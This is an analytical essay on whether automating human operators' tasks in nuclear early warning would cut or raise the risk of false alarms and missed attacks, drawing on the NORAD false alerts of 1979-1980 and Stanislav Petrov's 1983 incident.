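# Would Removing Human Operators from Nuclear Early Warning Reduce or Increase the Risk of Error?

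## How missile warning works and where people decide

A nuclear early warning system consists of the satellites, radars, computers and command posts used to detect missile launches and judge whether they threaten a country. The operators on duty interpret the warning data and decide whether to pass a warning on. They do not order launches. In the United States only the president can do that, but the information the president receives about an attack depends on what operators and their commanders have concluded by then.

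Operators have caused some false alarms and stopped others that machines caused, so people disagree about handing some or all of the operators' work to machine learning, software that picks up patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Software does not get tired or press the wrong key, but it may lack the background knowledge that lets a person see that a report makes no sense. Which of these matters more depends on the step in the warning process, so this section follows one warning from start to finish. The example is a missile fired from Russia at the United States, because American procedure is much better documented than Russian or Chinese procedure.

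### From the rocket motor to the president

The motor of a large ballistic missile burns for four to seven minutes, and US infrared satellites can detect the heat. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) puts the first detection at about one minute after launch. This timeline is an unofficial reconstruction by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and persistent critic of American launch procedures. After detection, software compares the heat with the infrared signatures of earlier launches. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) described this method to the US Senate after a run of false alerts. A computer then joins successive sensor readings into a track, which represents a single moving object that may or may not be a missile.

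People review the satellite data almost as soon as it arrives. *Space Warning Squadrons* (2022), a Space Operations Command directive, requires the squadron that runs the satellites from Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado to analyse and validate the data before passing it on. The directive also states that satellite reports "cannot, by themselves, provide unambiguous strategic warning." Aurora and solar glare can resemble a launch.

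The rule of dual phenomenology therefore requires two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics to check a warning. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the usual pair is infrared satellites and radar. Glare can resemble a rocket motor in satellite data, but it gives a radar nothing to track. The main American warning radars are in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. Knight-Boyle (2025) estimated in *All the King's Weapons* that they could detect an intercontinental missile roughly ten minutes after launch.

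Ten minutes is late, as Blair's timeline makes plain:

| Minutes after launch | What happens | Who or what acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the motor and sends data to the command posts | Machines |
| By 4 | Warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in a missile threat | Operators |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, officers notify the president | Officers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of US Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, briefs the president on the threat and the options | Commander |
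| 10 to 15 | Radars detect the missile; teams confirm the attack; computers update the predicted impact areas | Machines and operators |
| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates | President |
| 17 to 20 | The president chooses an option; the Pentagon checks the president's identity and sends the order | President and officers |
| 22 to 27 | American land-based missiles leave their silos | Launch crews |
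| 27 to 30 | Russian warheads begin to detonate | |

The president is on the line, and has probably heard the options for retaliation, before the second sensor detects anything. Dual phenomenology therefore determines when the warning teams can confirm an attack, but not when they alert the president. For those first ten minutes, the main check on a satellite report is the judgement of the people reading it, helped by other satellites and any available intelligence. They have three or four minutes to decide whether a warning is genuine, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016). Part of the decision concerns intent. A real missile might turn out to be a research and development launch, as a deputy commander of NORAD, the joint US-Canadian command that warns of attack on North America, told Canadian parliamentarians in testimony on openparliament.ca.

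How quickly a warning reaches the president depends on the kind of attack it appears to show. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that the process grows "from the bottom up", with more senior people joining a call until, if necessary, someone adds the president. In a massive surprise attack, though, officers would probably bring the president in immediately. That makes sense if the attack is real, but it also means that fewer people would assess a false alarm showing hundreds of missiles before it reached the president than one showing two.

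The time pressure comes from launch on warning, which means firing nuclear missiles after a warning of attack but before the attacking warheads land. A president can always choose to wait, but one who wants to use the land-based missiles before they are at risk has to decide within the thirty minutes or so that an intercontinental missile takes to arrive from Russia. Missiles from submarines near the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service, and some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information. Defenders of launch on warning reply that a president is unlikely to interpret an ambiguous warning as an all-out attack. Blair (2007), however, described much of the decision process as "quasi-automatic", with people working through a checklist. If Blair is right, having people at every step ensures less independent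 thought than one might hope.

### Who confers, and when

Operators reach their conclusions in consultation with others. Hart and Goldwater describe three levels of conference in use in 1980, each bringing in more senior people than the last.

In a Missile Display Conference, duty officers at four command posts compared what their screens showed. The posts were NORAD, the Strategic Air Command (which then controlled the bombers and land-based missiles), the Pentagon's command centre and its backup in Maryland. The conference ended when the commander of NORAD judged whether the available data indicated a threat to North America. The command posts held thousands of these conferences in eighteen months.

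If the NORAD commander thought a threat was possible, a Threat Assessment Conference followed. It included people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's senior military officer, and could order early steps to help forces survive, such as preparing an airborne command post for take-off. The next level was the Missile Attack Conference, which included the president and had never been convened as of October 1980.

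A similar ladder survives. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a partly redacted Strategic Command instruction on missile warning from September 2011. Newer rules may have replaced it, though Hayes thinks the basic design still holds. The conferences now have names such as National Event and National Threat. The commander of NORAD assesses only attacks on North America. Regional commanders report on attacks against US forces and allies in their areas, and Strategic Command takes over the assessment if a regional commander cannot make it.

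In peacetime, the instruction requires crews who warn of shorter-range missiles aimed at forces abroad to take two separate actions to release a report, such as pressing the release button twice. This is meant to prevent accidental releases. In a crisis or a war, the site commander may reduce the requirement to one action, which saves a moment but removes the safeguard when a mistaken report could do the most harm.

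The same crews use the term "false report" when an operator releases a report of an event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria. The crew must cancel it at once. A "double release" reports one real missile under two track numbers, so that it looks like two. A "mission failure" occurs when an operator does not release a report of a missile that met the criteria. Only the last term includes the word "failure", which could lead a crew member to conclude that failing to report a real missile is worse than sending a false report.

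### Two ways to be wrong

A false alarm is a report of an attack when there is none, and a missed attack is a real one that is reported too late or not at all. No detector setting eliminates both errors, as a simple calculation with invented numbers shows.

Suppose software gives every hot spot on Earth a score for how closely it resembles a rocket motor. Harmless events average 40 points and real launches average 70, and in both groups the scores spread around the average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The two curves overlap, so some odd fires outscore some faint missiles. Now choose the score at which the system raises an alert:

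| Alert at | Harmless events flagged | Launches missed |
|---|---|---|
| 45 points | 31% | 0.6% |
| 55 points | 7% | 7% |
| 65 points | 0.6% | 31% |

Moving the line reduces one kind of error but increases the other. According to the Strategic Command instruction, as quoted by Hayes, the balance between doing the job and producing "anomalous" reports can be adjusted, but the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated". For short-range missiles aimed at troops abroad, American commanders have chosen "assured warning", which puts speed first and accepts more false reports, but for an attack on the United States itself, the instruction requires unambiguous warning.

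Reducing both errors at once requires a better sensor, which would move the curves further apart, or a second source of information. Suppose two sensors each have an alert threshold of 55 points, their mistakes are independent, and both must agree before an alert is issued. Together they will flag only about 0.4% of harmless events, but they will miss about 13% of launches because either sensor can block the alert. Waiting for the radar also delays the alert by minutes.

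The 0.4% also holds only if the safeguards are independent. A common-cause failure is one fault that defeats several safeguards people had counted as separate. Satellites and radars use different physics, but their data may then run through the same computers and cables. In the 1980 system, the radars watching for intercontinental missiles reported only to NORAD, which passed its analysis to the other three command posts. Data on submarine-launched missiles went to all four posts directly as well as through NORAD, so duty officers could compare the two versions. This made a fault in NORAD's equipment easier to spot in the data on submarine-launched missiles than in the data on intercontinental ones.

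How much trust an alert deserves also depends on the base rate, which is how often the event happens, regardless of any sensor reading. For nuclear missile attack, the rate so far is zero, but missile launches are common. Hayes cites six to twenty in a quiet shift at Buckley, and hundreds in a day during recent wars. Nearly all of an operator's experience is therefore with real missiles that do not threaten the operator's own country.

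### Four jobs a machine could take over

"Removing operators" can refer to any of four jobs, and the risks differ a good deal between them.

Detection means picking out a launch from the background. Machines have long done most of this work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* described sensors in the 1980s that sent launch data to NORAD automatically. Few people would want to reverse this automation, because no crew could monitor raw infrared data from the whole planet.

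The next job is sorting tracks, which means working out which ones are missiles, of what type, and whether they are heading anywhere that matters. Computers already calculate likely impact areas, while operators check the results and decide what to release. Much of the current interest in AI concerns this job. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, expect AI to combine data from many sensors to reduce false positives and confirm threats faster. They also expect it to be used in decision-support systems, software that sorts, combines or summarises information for the people who must decide. The obvious worry is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use. Developers can train a model on plenty of test launches, but they have no recordings of a nuclear attack, and an enemy planning one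 would have every reason to make it look unfamiliar.

The teams who report their confidence at minute four and the commander of NORAD still judge whether an attack is under way. Software could take over that judgement formally, by issuing the assessment itself, or in practice, without any change to the rules. The second could happen through automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output or to overlook what it fails to flag. An operator who has three minutes and sees "high confidence" on a screen may approve the software's assessment without making an independent judgement.

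The last job is launching weapons in response. The governments that have spoken about this, including the United States, promise to keep it under human control.

There are two common arrangements between doing a job by hand and automating it completely. With a human in the loop, nothing goes forward until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine proceeds unless a person stops it. If the operator is confused, away from the desk or too slow, an in-the-loop system sends no warning and may miss an attack, while an on-the-loop system sends the warning unexamined and risks a false alarm. Changing from "in" to "on" therefore shifts the balance of errors from missed attacks toward false alarms, even if the software and the person stay the same.

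Removing a person from any one of these jobs reduces the risk of error only if the errors people cause outweigh the ones they catch. People can start false alarms, and they could dismiss a real attack or report it too late. They can also catch the error when a machine reports a nonexistent attack or misses a real one. The errors people cause are easier to study, because a person who sends out a false warning tends to end up in an official inquiry, while an operator who correctly ignores a strange track leaves much less of a record. The Senate published conference counts in 1980, but Hayes found no comparable public figures for how many events today's crews detect and dismiss.

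## The false alerts at NORAD in 1979 and 1980

In 1979 American duty officers held 1,544 routine Missile Display Conferences, about four a day, according to Hart and Goldwater. They called one when a sensor had picked up something harmless, or when technicians had moved or adjusted a sensor. They held another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. Both kinds became more frequent in 1980, with 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats in the first half of the year alone.

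Only four incidents in those eighteen months led to a Threat Assessment Conference, the next level. If all four were among the 147 possible threats, officers dealt with the other 143, about 97%, at the lowest level.

| Date | What set off the alert | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 1979 | A radar in Oregon registered a missile launch from a submarine, perhaps because of a falling rocket body | No second radar had the track, and the predicted time of impact passed |
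| 9 November 1979 | Simulated attack data entered the live warning system | Satellites and radars had detected nothing |
| 15 March 1980 | Soviet forces fired missiles from the Kuril Islands in training, and the possible impact area of one included part of North America | The missiles came down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east |
| 3 June 1980 | A faulty chip corrupted messages from NORAD to other command posts | Satellites and radars had detected nothing |

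GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the auditors of Congress, lists a fifth conference on 6 June 1980. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memo from the same day, places the 6 June incident at a lower level, so the correct count is probably four. That number was not exceptional. William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, joined these calls for the White House. In *Daily Report Item* (1978), he counted three such conferences by late June 1978, the latest caused by a computer mistake in a radar system.

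None of the four alerts began with an operator misreading a screen. This is only weak evidence in the operators' favour, because the list would not include a misreading that a colleague corrected at the lowest level.

The October alert is the least known of the four and a good example of what a person on duty can add. Odom (1979) described it the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*. (The SIOP was the American nuclear war plan.) One of three West Coast radars indicated, with "high confidence", that a submarine had fired a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Under the procedures, the duty officer at the Pentagon should have started a more urgent call that included Brzezinski and the defence secretary. The officer considered it and held off, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. A program that followed the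 written procedure would have made the call, because the procedure in October 1979 included neither of the officer's reasons, though an engineer could have programmed both.

The cause remained unclear. Hart and Goldwater attributed the alert to a rocket body about to fall out of orbit. Two days after the alert, however, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, reported that further investigation had made a falling Soviet object seem less likely, and that the radar's software should have recognised one anyway.

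### Simulated missiles on live screens

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on the missile warning displays in Cheyenne Mountain, NORAD's underground headquarters in Colorado. The screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to a headline from the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents. The system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed.

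The best account of the next few minutes is a memo to Carter from Harold Brown, the defence secretary, which Odom (1979) forwarded to his superiors in *NORAD False Alarm*. NORAD's staff could not tell at once that the data were false, so they began the procedures for a mass raid, and the Pentagon's duty officer called a Threat Assessment Conference. Within a minute, officers at the Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon noticed that the data coming directly from the sensors did not match NORAD's display. Staff at NORAD began to notice at about the same time. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had produced nothing to support the launches on the display, and the radars had no trace of the 200 or more submarine-launched missiles supposedly on their way. The conference dismissed the attack as false in under six minutes.

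By then some forces had reacted. NORAD launched ten fighters. The aircraft from which the president would direct a nuclear war also took off, without him, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Accounts differ on whether nuclear forces reacted. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* says that missile crews went on heightened alert and bomber crews headed for their planes. But Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft or other nuclear forces had changed their alert status, and the Department of State (1979) told American allies the same.

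Brown's private memo to the president seems more reliable than the State Department's message, because the message also attributed the fighters' take-off to an earlier alert. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who investigated these incidents, found that there had been no such alert.

Robert Gates, later head of the CIA, told a more dramatic version in a 1996 memoir. As Brzezinski described it to Gates, Odom telephoned at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called again to report 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from waking Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches. Gates heard the story second-hand and wrote it down long afterwards, and three calls would barely fit into Brown's six minutes. NORAD officers told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start. If both accounts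 are accurate, that assessment was slow to reach Brzezinski.

### Was it a wrong tape?

Newspapers reported, based on Pentagon briefings, that someone at NORAD had mistakenly loaded a training tape into the live system. Gates repeats this, and UPI (2019) still described the episode as a "nearly catastrophic blunder". In this version, human error caused the alert, which supports the case for automation.

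The National Security Archive calls the story a distortion. NORAD was using software that simulated a Soviet attack to test its new 427M computer system, and the simulation somehow crossed into the regular warning display. NORAD's commander, James Hartinger, summarized four months of investigation in a letter to the head of the Air Force (Hartinger 1980). Investigators had been unable to reproduce the failure, and Hartinger left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it.

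So the November alert cannot be confidently classified as either human or machine error. Even if someone made a mistake with a tape, that person was testing a computer, not interpreting warning data. Replacing the operators with software would not have removed the tester, and would probably have created more software to test.

An earlier funding decision mattered more. NORAD's officers told Hart that they had recognised the danger of testing on the live system and had asked for money for a separate computer, but had not received it. Explanations that blame the tape or a computer fault omit this.

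Brown assured Carter in November that the same thing could not happen again, because nobody would now connect the test computer to the main system without coordination and warning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data was treated as real twice in March 1980. On 5 March, a computer treated a simulated target as real during a test of a new radar site. On 6 March, someone at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch to the wrong position, and test data went out as real data. The two memos in the file disagree about whether the mistake began in Australia or with the order from Colorado.

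Neither event alarmed anyone. On 6 March a general was supervising, and all the users had received 72 hours' notice and were already on a voice line together. The new rule had made sure that people were expecting the test data, although it had not kept the data out of the live system.

### The eight-minute discrepancy

One document might change the assessment of the November alert. According to the National Security Archive's headline, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the missiles appeared that an "attack was underway". If so, the operators examined the false data for eight minutes and believed it, which would be about the worst operator error in the record.

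The headline is probably mistaken, and the simplest explanation is that a "no" was dropped. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* also gives a figure of eight minutes, but as the time NORAD took to assess that *no* strategic attack was under way. By the same account, the test data ran for only three minutes. Brown and the State Department both wrote that the alert was rejected in under six minutes. Later events also fit this reading, because a confirmed attack by hundreds of missiles would have led to a Missile Attack Conference with the president, and none took place. The six-minute figure might run to the end of the discussion and the eight-minute figure to NORAD's formal assessment, though that is a guess.

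November therefore belongs among the false alarms that operators caught, with the reservation that they caught it after aircraft had taken off.

### A chip that wrote 2s

NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by continuously sending them a message in the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. In late May 1980, a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s at random, in different places for different recipients, so that 000 missiles could become 002 or 200.

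The chip sat in a small computer that turned the results of NORAD's analysis into messages for the other posts. NORAD's own screens received their data by another route, so they never showed the false missiles, as Brown explained to Carter in the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). The staff at NORAD, who were responsible for judging whether an attack was under way, also could not see what the system was sending out, so only the other posts could see the problem.

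On 28 May SAC's screen showed 2,020 missiles for six seconds, too briefly for anyone to react. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June it showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more eighteen seconds later, and soon 200. SAC's staff telephoned NORAD, where nobody had any sign of a launch. Within two minutes, SAC's duty controller ordered the bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. SAC did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous, because bombers on the ground would have only minutes to escape. After six minutes the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. After twelve, the Pentagon's screen began to show 200 missiles, and a little later 220 intercontinental ones, all of which had supposedly landed already.

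The Pentagon's duty officer then called a Threat Assessment Conference. Hart and Goldwater explain that the officer meant to end the incident by letting everyone hear that there was no threat. But calling the conference also triggered certain precautions automatically. The Pacific Command's airborne command post prepared for take-off, left the ground after NORAD's commander had already confirmed that there was no attack, and stayed in the air for several hours. *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD chronology (Budura, 1980), also notes that the Atlantic command made its own mistaken report of submarine missiles. People had rejected the data within minutes, but they and their procedures then kept the incident going for most of half an hour.

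NORAD's engineers added a program to catch the error if it came back. They then ran the system in the same configuration as on 3 June, hoping to reproduce the fault and find its source. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and the new program failed to stop the false data. SAC's crews started their engines again. This time NORAD declared within minutes that it had no confidence in the displays, and the incident did not go beyond a display conference.

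Engineers eventually traced the fault to the chip. But in July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make it fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark next to that sentence.

### Could a program have made the same checks?

Air Force staff gave Hart and Goldwater three reasons for rejecting the June data: no sensor had detected any missiles, the numbers did not fit any pattern a real attack would produce, and the displays differed between command posts.

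A program needs very little code to compare NORAD's messages with the sensor data. If a message lists 200 missiles and the direct satellite and radar data show none, the program flags the message. In 1980, the command posts were already receiving all the information such a program needed, on the same display boards as the false numbers.

Judging whether an attack is under way is harder when the direct data stop arriving. Officers in November 1979 gave weight to the lack of detections because they knew that the satellites and radars were working. A program would need the same knowledge, and a rule for what to do when a link goes dead. If it treats a dead link as "no attack", it could well miss an attack by an enemy who cuts the link first, but if it treats a dead link as an attack, every broken cable will cause a false alarm. An operator has the same problem but can telephone the radar site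 and ask what is happening.

Checking the pattern is difficult because the rules depend on somebody's idea of how an attack would unfold. A programmer could easily have written rules to reject the June data, which showed hundreds of missiles appearing within seconds of the first two and missiles landing without having been in flight. Most of the false counts also consisted entirely of 0s and 2s. But the November data came from people who had set out to imitate an attack, and the data looked realistic enough that NORAD's staff could not dismiss them on sight.

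A machine learning model might have done worse than the staff on this point. Because there are no recordings of a real attack, developers would have to train the model largely on simulations, and the November data also came from a simulation. A model trained that way could easily have given those data its highest score.

Comparing what the command posts see is also simple to program, provided that the posts have a separate channel for exchanging it. This check worked in June because the chip corrupted each message differently. If it had put the same 2s into every message, the posts' screens would have matched, which would have looked like confirmation. Roughly this happened in November, when the same false data reached everybody from one source. A program that counted four matching screens as four pieces of evidence would have made this common-cause failure look more like a real attack.

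Of the three checks, only the comparison with the sensors worked in both incidents, and it is easy to automate. The operators' main contribution in June was to make a check that nobody had yet programmed. This gives them less credit than the usual story of human wisdom overruling the machine, but the ability to make such checks is still very valuable. The 427M system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, according to GAO, and nobody could have listed in advance everything that might go wrong with it.

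The program's failure on 6 June weakens the argument that the right check would have solved the problem. Engineers knew what the false messages looked like and wrote software to recognise them, but it failed three days after the original fault. They could presumably have got it right with more time, but in the meantime people had to catch the error again.

### What NORAD repaired

After the November 1979 false alert, the Air Force finally paid for a separate test centre in Colorado Springs. It cost $16 million and had a working equivalent of the 427M system, so engineers could test software without using the live one. GAO judged that this type of false alert should not recur. The centre removed one cause of false alarms but did not make operators or software better at recognising them.

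The changes after June were also mostly ordinary engineering. NORAD stopped testing its lines with blank attack warnings and used a plain status message instead. One bad digit could turn the old test message into a report of an attack, whereas a fault would now have to produce a whole warning message. NORAD also added an alarm in its command post that would sound if any message with missile numbers went out.

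Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sender calculates a short number from the contents of a message and attaches it, and the receiver repeats the calculation. If the results differ, the message changed on the way. The check detects only errors introduced after the sender's calculation. If a faulty chip has already put 2s in the message, the check number will still be valid. NORAD therefore added programs to trace each message through its preparation and confirm that the output matched the input.

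Other repairs gave people more to do. NORAD's staff got a display of what they were transmitting to the other command posts. According to GAO, the commander of NORAD now released all outgoing warning messages, whereas in November the system had sent them automatically. This put a human in the loop where there had been none. The command posts also began to keep a voice line permanently open. A fact sheet that Brzezinski (1980) circulated describes the line as a way to override false computer indications.

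SAC changed its rules as well. Its duty officer had been instructed to alert the bomber crews upon any indication of an attack, and did so on 3 June. The officer exercised little judgement in those two minutes because the instruction left no room for it. Under the new rule, the officer would in most conditions first compare NORAD's data with the data arriving directly from the sensors. Budura describes a stricter rule, under which SAC would not react until NORAD reported medium or high confidence in its system or the direct data showed something.

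NORAD also switched to its backup computer, which used entirely different hardware and software from the one that had failed. This protected against a repeat of the same fault, but Brown noted that the backup lacked some of the displays that helped staff assess an attack in detail.

None of these repairs removed an operator. The Air Force reduced the risk of error by separating test data from live data, making messages harder to corrupt, and giving people better information and in some places more authority. Nobody seems to have considered removing operators, so the repairs do not prove that doing so would have been a mistake. But they mean that a fair case for replacing operators today has to compare software with a well-engineered system that still has people in it, not with NORAD as it stood in May 1980.

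The National Security Archive reports that Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, wrote in the early 1990s that warning system failures had continued after 1980, despite the repairs, but had not triggered alert measures. If he was right, at least part of the improvement was in how forces responded to false data.

### Would the operators have recognised a real attack?

Hart and Goldwater concluded that in June 1980 the electronics had produced false information and "the human part correctly evaluated it". In their view, the United States had never been close to starting a nuclear war. The State Department agreed. Bartholomew (1980), in *False Alarm on Soviet Missile Attack*, compared the computer to a burglar alarm, with no direct role in any decision to retaliate. GAO, however, wrote that the false warnings had "nearly caused an international crisis".

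In November 1979 Brown found the episode reassuring overall, because people had acted sensibly and the design let them override computer mistakes. By June 1980 he was telling Carter that the situation was "very serious" and that the incidents had further weakened his confidence in the computers. But he remained confident in the people. In another memo that month, quoted by Time, he acknowledged that the automated parts of the system might occasionally mislead but saw "no chance" of any irretrievable action as a result.

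None of the 147 possible threats that Hart and Goldwater counted was an attack on North America, so always answering "no attack" would have matched the final verdict every time. The record is good evidence that operators could stop a false alarm before it went too far, but it gives no evidence of how often they would miss a real attack. Testing software on the same events would leave the same gap.

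Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" at the command posts after everyone had agreed that the June data were false, while officers tried to work out where the numbers were coming from. They asked whether the same officers could have dealt with a real attack that arrived after a burst of stray data. They thought checklists would help under that pressure but could not cover every combination of events, and they were not sure that the training struck the right balance between following the list and using judgement. On 3 June the Threat Assessment Conference ended thirty-two minutes after the first false display, roughly the flight time of a missile from Russia.

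Brown also worried that after enough false alarms somebody would ignore a real one. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet policy, had complained in November of "complacency" about false alerts. The operators' success could make this worse, because each false alarm they correctly dismiss gives them another reason to expect that the next one is false too, an expectation that is right for most purposes.

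Sagan argues that luck helped resolve both alerts. The sensor comparison settled them quickly because the sensors had detected nothing. But Soviet forces regularly tested missiles, and in March 1980 a training launch alone was enough to start a Threat Assessment Conference. If the chip had failed during those few minutes, or during a political crisis, officers would have seen real launches in the satellite data and hundreds of false missiles in NORAD's, and would have had to work out that the two were unrelated. A program that checked only whether the sensors had detected anything would have let the false warning through. One that compared the number and direction of the missiles would have done better, if its designers had anticipated that case.

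## Soviet and Russian false warnings in 1983 and 1995

People who argue for keeping operators in early warning probably cite Stanislav Petrov most often. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet computer reported that the United States had fired five nuclear missiles, and Petrov, the lieutenant colonel on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. According to NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, his decision "may have saved the world from an all-out nuclear war". He certainly made a good decision under great pressure, but it is much less clear whether it prevented a war.

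### What the satellites reported

The warning came from Oko ("eye"), a group of satellites that watched American missile fields. Soviet radars could give the country's leaders up to fifteen minutes' notice of an attack. The Soviet Union hoped satellites would extend this to about thirty minutes, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000).

The Oko satellites were not very reliable. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, found that only seven of the first thirteen worked for more than 100 days. Each satellite carried an explosive charge that went off if it lost contact with the ground, and eleven of the first 31 blew up this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983. The system went on combat duty only in 1982 and continued to have faults after that.

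An Oko satellite could detect a missile's burning motor against the blackness of space but not against the Earth, so it watched the missile fields at a grazing angle. At that angle, the atmosphere also absorbed much of the sunlight reflected from the ground.

Shortly after midnight in Moscow, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was about 32,000 kilometres up, and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana lay directly between it and the sun. Forden and colleagues think high clouds over the base reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensor. Clouds normally scatter sunlight in every direction, but near the equinox the sun, clouds and satellite could line up so that far more of it reached the sensor. They call this a "guess", though it fits the satellite's position and the changes Soviet engineers made later. Podvig's article gives the compatible explanation that the software could not handle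 reflections of the sun.

In BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled a siren and a red screen with the word "launch" on it. The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The system then reported four more launches, and the alert changed from "launch" to "missile strike".

Petrov's centre checked the satellites' warnings before passing them to the main early warning command centre. He could neither order nor forbid a launch. BBC News describes him telephoning army headquarters to report a malfunction, although the same article states that he "decided not to report" the launches. Petrov told the Danish journalist Anna Libak that the computer had automatically sent the alert to the next command post. When he rang, the officer there answered "I can see it" and told him to do his job (Libak, 2004, in *Nuclear War*). Petrov therefore added his judgement that the alarm was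 false to a report that had already gone up the chain.

Twenty-three minutes later nothing had exploded, and he knew that he was right.

### Could a program have reached the same conclusion?

Petrov gave slightly different reasons in different interviews, but most accounts include the small number of missiles, his distrust of a new system and the lack of radar confirmation. He had often heard that an American attack would be massive, and in *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'*, David Hoffman's 1999 interview for the Washington Post, he said that people "don't start it with only five missiles". He also admitted that the decision was partly a guess.

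The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it may seem. The radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, about fifteen minutes before impact. A missile from Montana takes half an hour or more to arrive, so for roughly the first fifteen minutes the radars would have shown nothing even during a real attack. Petrov told Libak that he had eight to ten minutes to decide. If he decided within that time, the radars could not yet have confirmed the attack or ruled it out.

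The satellite pictures were probably more useful. According to Podvig, the Oko satellites carried smaller telescopes that gave operators a second way to watch, and a real missile should have appeared on the monitors as a bright trail. Petrov's colleagues saw no trail, but under the protocol he was supposed to rely on the computer, and the observers were a support service. Chatham House mentions in its case studies of near nuclear use that poor weather prevented a visual check, so this evidence may also have been weak.

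Most of his reasons could have gone into a program, provided that somebody had thought of them beforehand:

| Petrov's reason | What a program would have needed |
|---|---|
| There were only five missiles | A rule about the size of a real first strike |
| No trail on the monitors | The satellite pictures and software that could interpret them |
| No radar tracks | The radar data and the time at which tracks should appear |
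| The line between day and night had just crossed the satellite's view | The sun's position, and the knowledge that reflections can look like a motor |
| The alert had passed 28 or 29 checks with a suspiciously perfect result | A record of how real launches usually scored |
| The system was new and faulty | The system's own history of failures |
| The Americans were not suicidal | A judgement about American intentions |

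The rule about the number of launches would have been the easiest to write, and it would have suited the system's purpose. Podvig explains that the Soviet military required the system to detect a large attack, not isolated launches. Yet the computer raised the level of alarm with each new reported launch, although all five reports probably had the same cause.

However, such a rule, like the pattern check at NORAD, assumes that an attack would begin in a certain way, and an enemy who learned of the rule could start with four missiles. In 1995, Russian officers worried about an attack that would begin with a single missile.

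After the false alarm, Soviet engineers changed the software to filter out reflections. From 1984 they apparently also kept a satellite over the Atlantic to watch the missile fields from a second angle, so that at least one view would always be free of glare. This remedy depends on having enough satellites, and Russia apparently has three warning satellites, according to a March 2025 headline in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive*. A machine learning model would have had much the same difficulty as the engineers in 1983. The alignment that causes the reflections occurs near the equinox and also requires the right clouds, so a year or so of data might not have contained an example.

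Petrov's other reasons for doubting the warning were his opinions of the system and of the Americans. Chatham House reports that he had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, which is a better basis for distrust than a gut feeling. His view of the Americans was a riskier basis. A Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people aboard, and Soviet intelligence was already looking for signs of an American first strike. An officer who gave more weight to the news that month might well have believed the computer. Knowledge from outside the sensor data can help expose a false alarm, but it can just as easily make one more convincing.

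### Did Petrov prevent a nuclear war?

Pavel Podvig, who runs the research project Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, does not think Stanislav Petrov saved the world. He argues in *Did Stanislav Petrov save the world in 1983* (2022) that Soviet forces planned to absorb an attack and retaliate with whatever survived, rather than launch on warning as the popular story assumes.

There were also at least three levels of command above Petrov's: the early warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. According to Podvig, the General Staff and the political leaders would at most have issued a preliminary command, which prepared the forces for a retaliatory strike, and would have fired nothing until nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet territory. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) quotes him as saying that "Nobody would've pressed the button".

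The timing of radar detection supports Podvig's view. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, the officers above him would have expected the radars to detect warheads a few minutes later, and would have noticed when none appeared.

But the argument also depends on everyone following the plan in one of the tensest months of the Cold War. Podvig (2005) wrote in *Reducing the risk of accidental launch* that launch on warning would become the main Soviet option in a serious crisis, when other information made an attack seem likely. He also conceded that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alert. If he had, someone at a higher level would probably have stopped the false alarm later, after more people had begun preparing for war. Petrov's decision was therefore valuable, but it probably did not prevent a nuclear war.

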